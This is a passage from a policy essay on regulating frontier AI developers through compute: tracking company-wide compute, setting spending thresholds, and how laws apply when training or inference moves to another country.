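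Companies are also easier to follow than individual computing jobs. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work among cloud providers and types of chip. Each provider sees only its own part, but Anthropic has to know where all of it is running. A regulator can therefore ask Anthropic for the complete record and compare it with what the providers report.

A company's total computing power also gives some idea of what it could train next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If they could all work together at 40% of top speed, they could train the example model in about 19 hours. A developer with that many chips can start a large training run at short notice by moving some of them from inference.

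Outside estimates of companies' computing power are too uncertain to be used to decide which companies a law covers. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, partly because Google uses its chips for many other things. A law would need figures from the companies and some way to check them.

Choosing the spending level at which the rules apply is also difficult. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. In recent twelve-month periods, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. A threshold of $1 billion would cover OpenAI and miss both Chinese companies, though their models may matter just as much for safety if they are only a few months behind. A much lower threshold would also cover companies that spend heavily on chips to recommend videos or recognize faces.

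A developer could also split into several companies, with one owning the model, another training it and a third selling it. The law would have to cover the whole group, similar to the American rule on remote access, which applies based on a customer's ultimate parent.

To help with the problem of size, a law could use training compute to decide which developers it covers, then apply its duties to everything those developers do with their models. *Beyond Training* also accepts training thresholds as a first filter, but not as a complete system. This approach seems better than relying on training or inference compute alone. It would still miss a developer that stayed below the threshold by using more compute at inference, so the government would also need the power to cover a company based on what its models can do.

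### What happens when the computing moves

Suppose the developer keeps its headquarters in country B but can move its training, inference or both to country A. The table shows whether three possible laws in B would still apply.

| Law in country B | Training moves | Inference moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers training in B | No | Yes | No |
| Covers inference in B | Yes | No | No |
| Covers companies based in B, wherever they compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

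If a developer moves only its training out of a country, a law on inference still gives that country's government some control. The government could require safety tests before the finished model runs on local chips. But the model already exists by then, and the developer can run it somewhere else if it fails.

If only inference moves, B can still supervise the model's training but loses direct access to the machines that answer requests. Chatbot users would hardly notice the move, because the extra delay is usually a fraction of a second. B could keep its rules in force by applying them to any service offered to people in B, wherever the chips are. The EU AI Act takes this approach, which also works if training moves.

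A government might instead require providers to run models inside the country, but it would have trouble checking that they did. According to *Beyond Training*, the providers' records show which region accepted a request or was supposed to handle it, but don't prove where the chips were. Anthropic's setting for where its models run offered only a choice between the United States and the whole world when Ansari checked it.

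If training and inference both move, the two laws tied to computing in B no longer apply. The company law still applies while the company stays, but B depends on the company's own records and on help from A or the data center operator. An established developer would find it expensive to move its headquarters as well. A new developer could avoid the law by starting in another country, and B could then reach it only through its sales, chips or cloud provider.

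A developer might also move part of the work to exploit a gap between the laws. If B regulates training above 10^25 FLOP, the developer could train a model at home with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and run it in A with many more attempts per answer. The training law wouldn't apply because the run was too small, and the inference law wouldn't apply because the chips were abroad. A company law would cover this model only if its threshold considered abilities as well as training compute.

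Once a developer publishes a model, it is almost impossible to control where inference happens, because users in B can run the model at home and a company in A can offer it as a service without asking the developer. If a developer plans to publish a model, B would have to require safety tests before the release.
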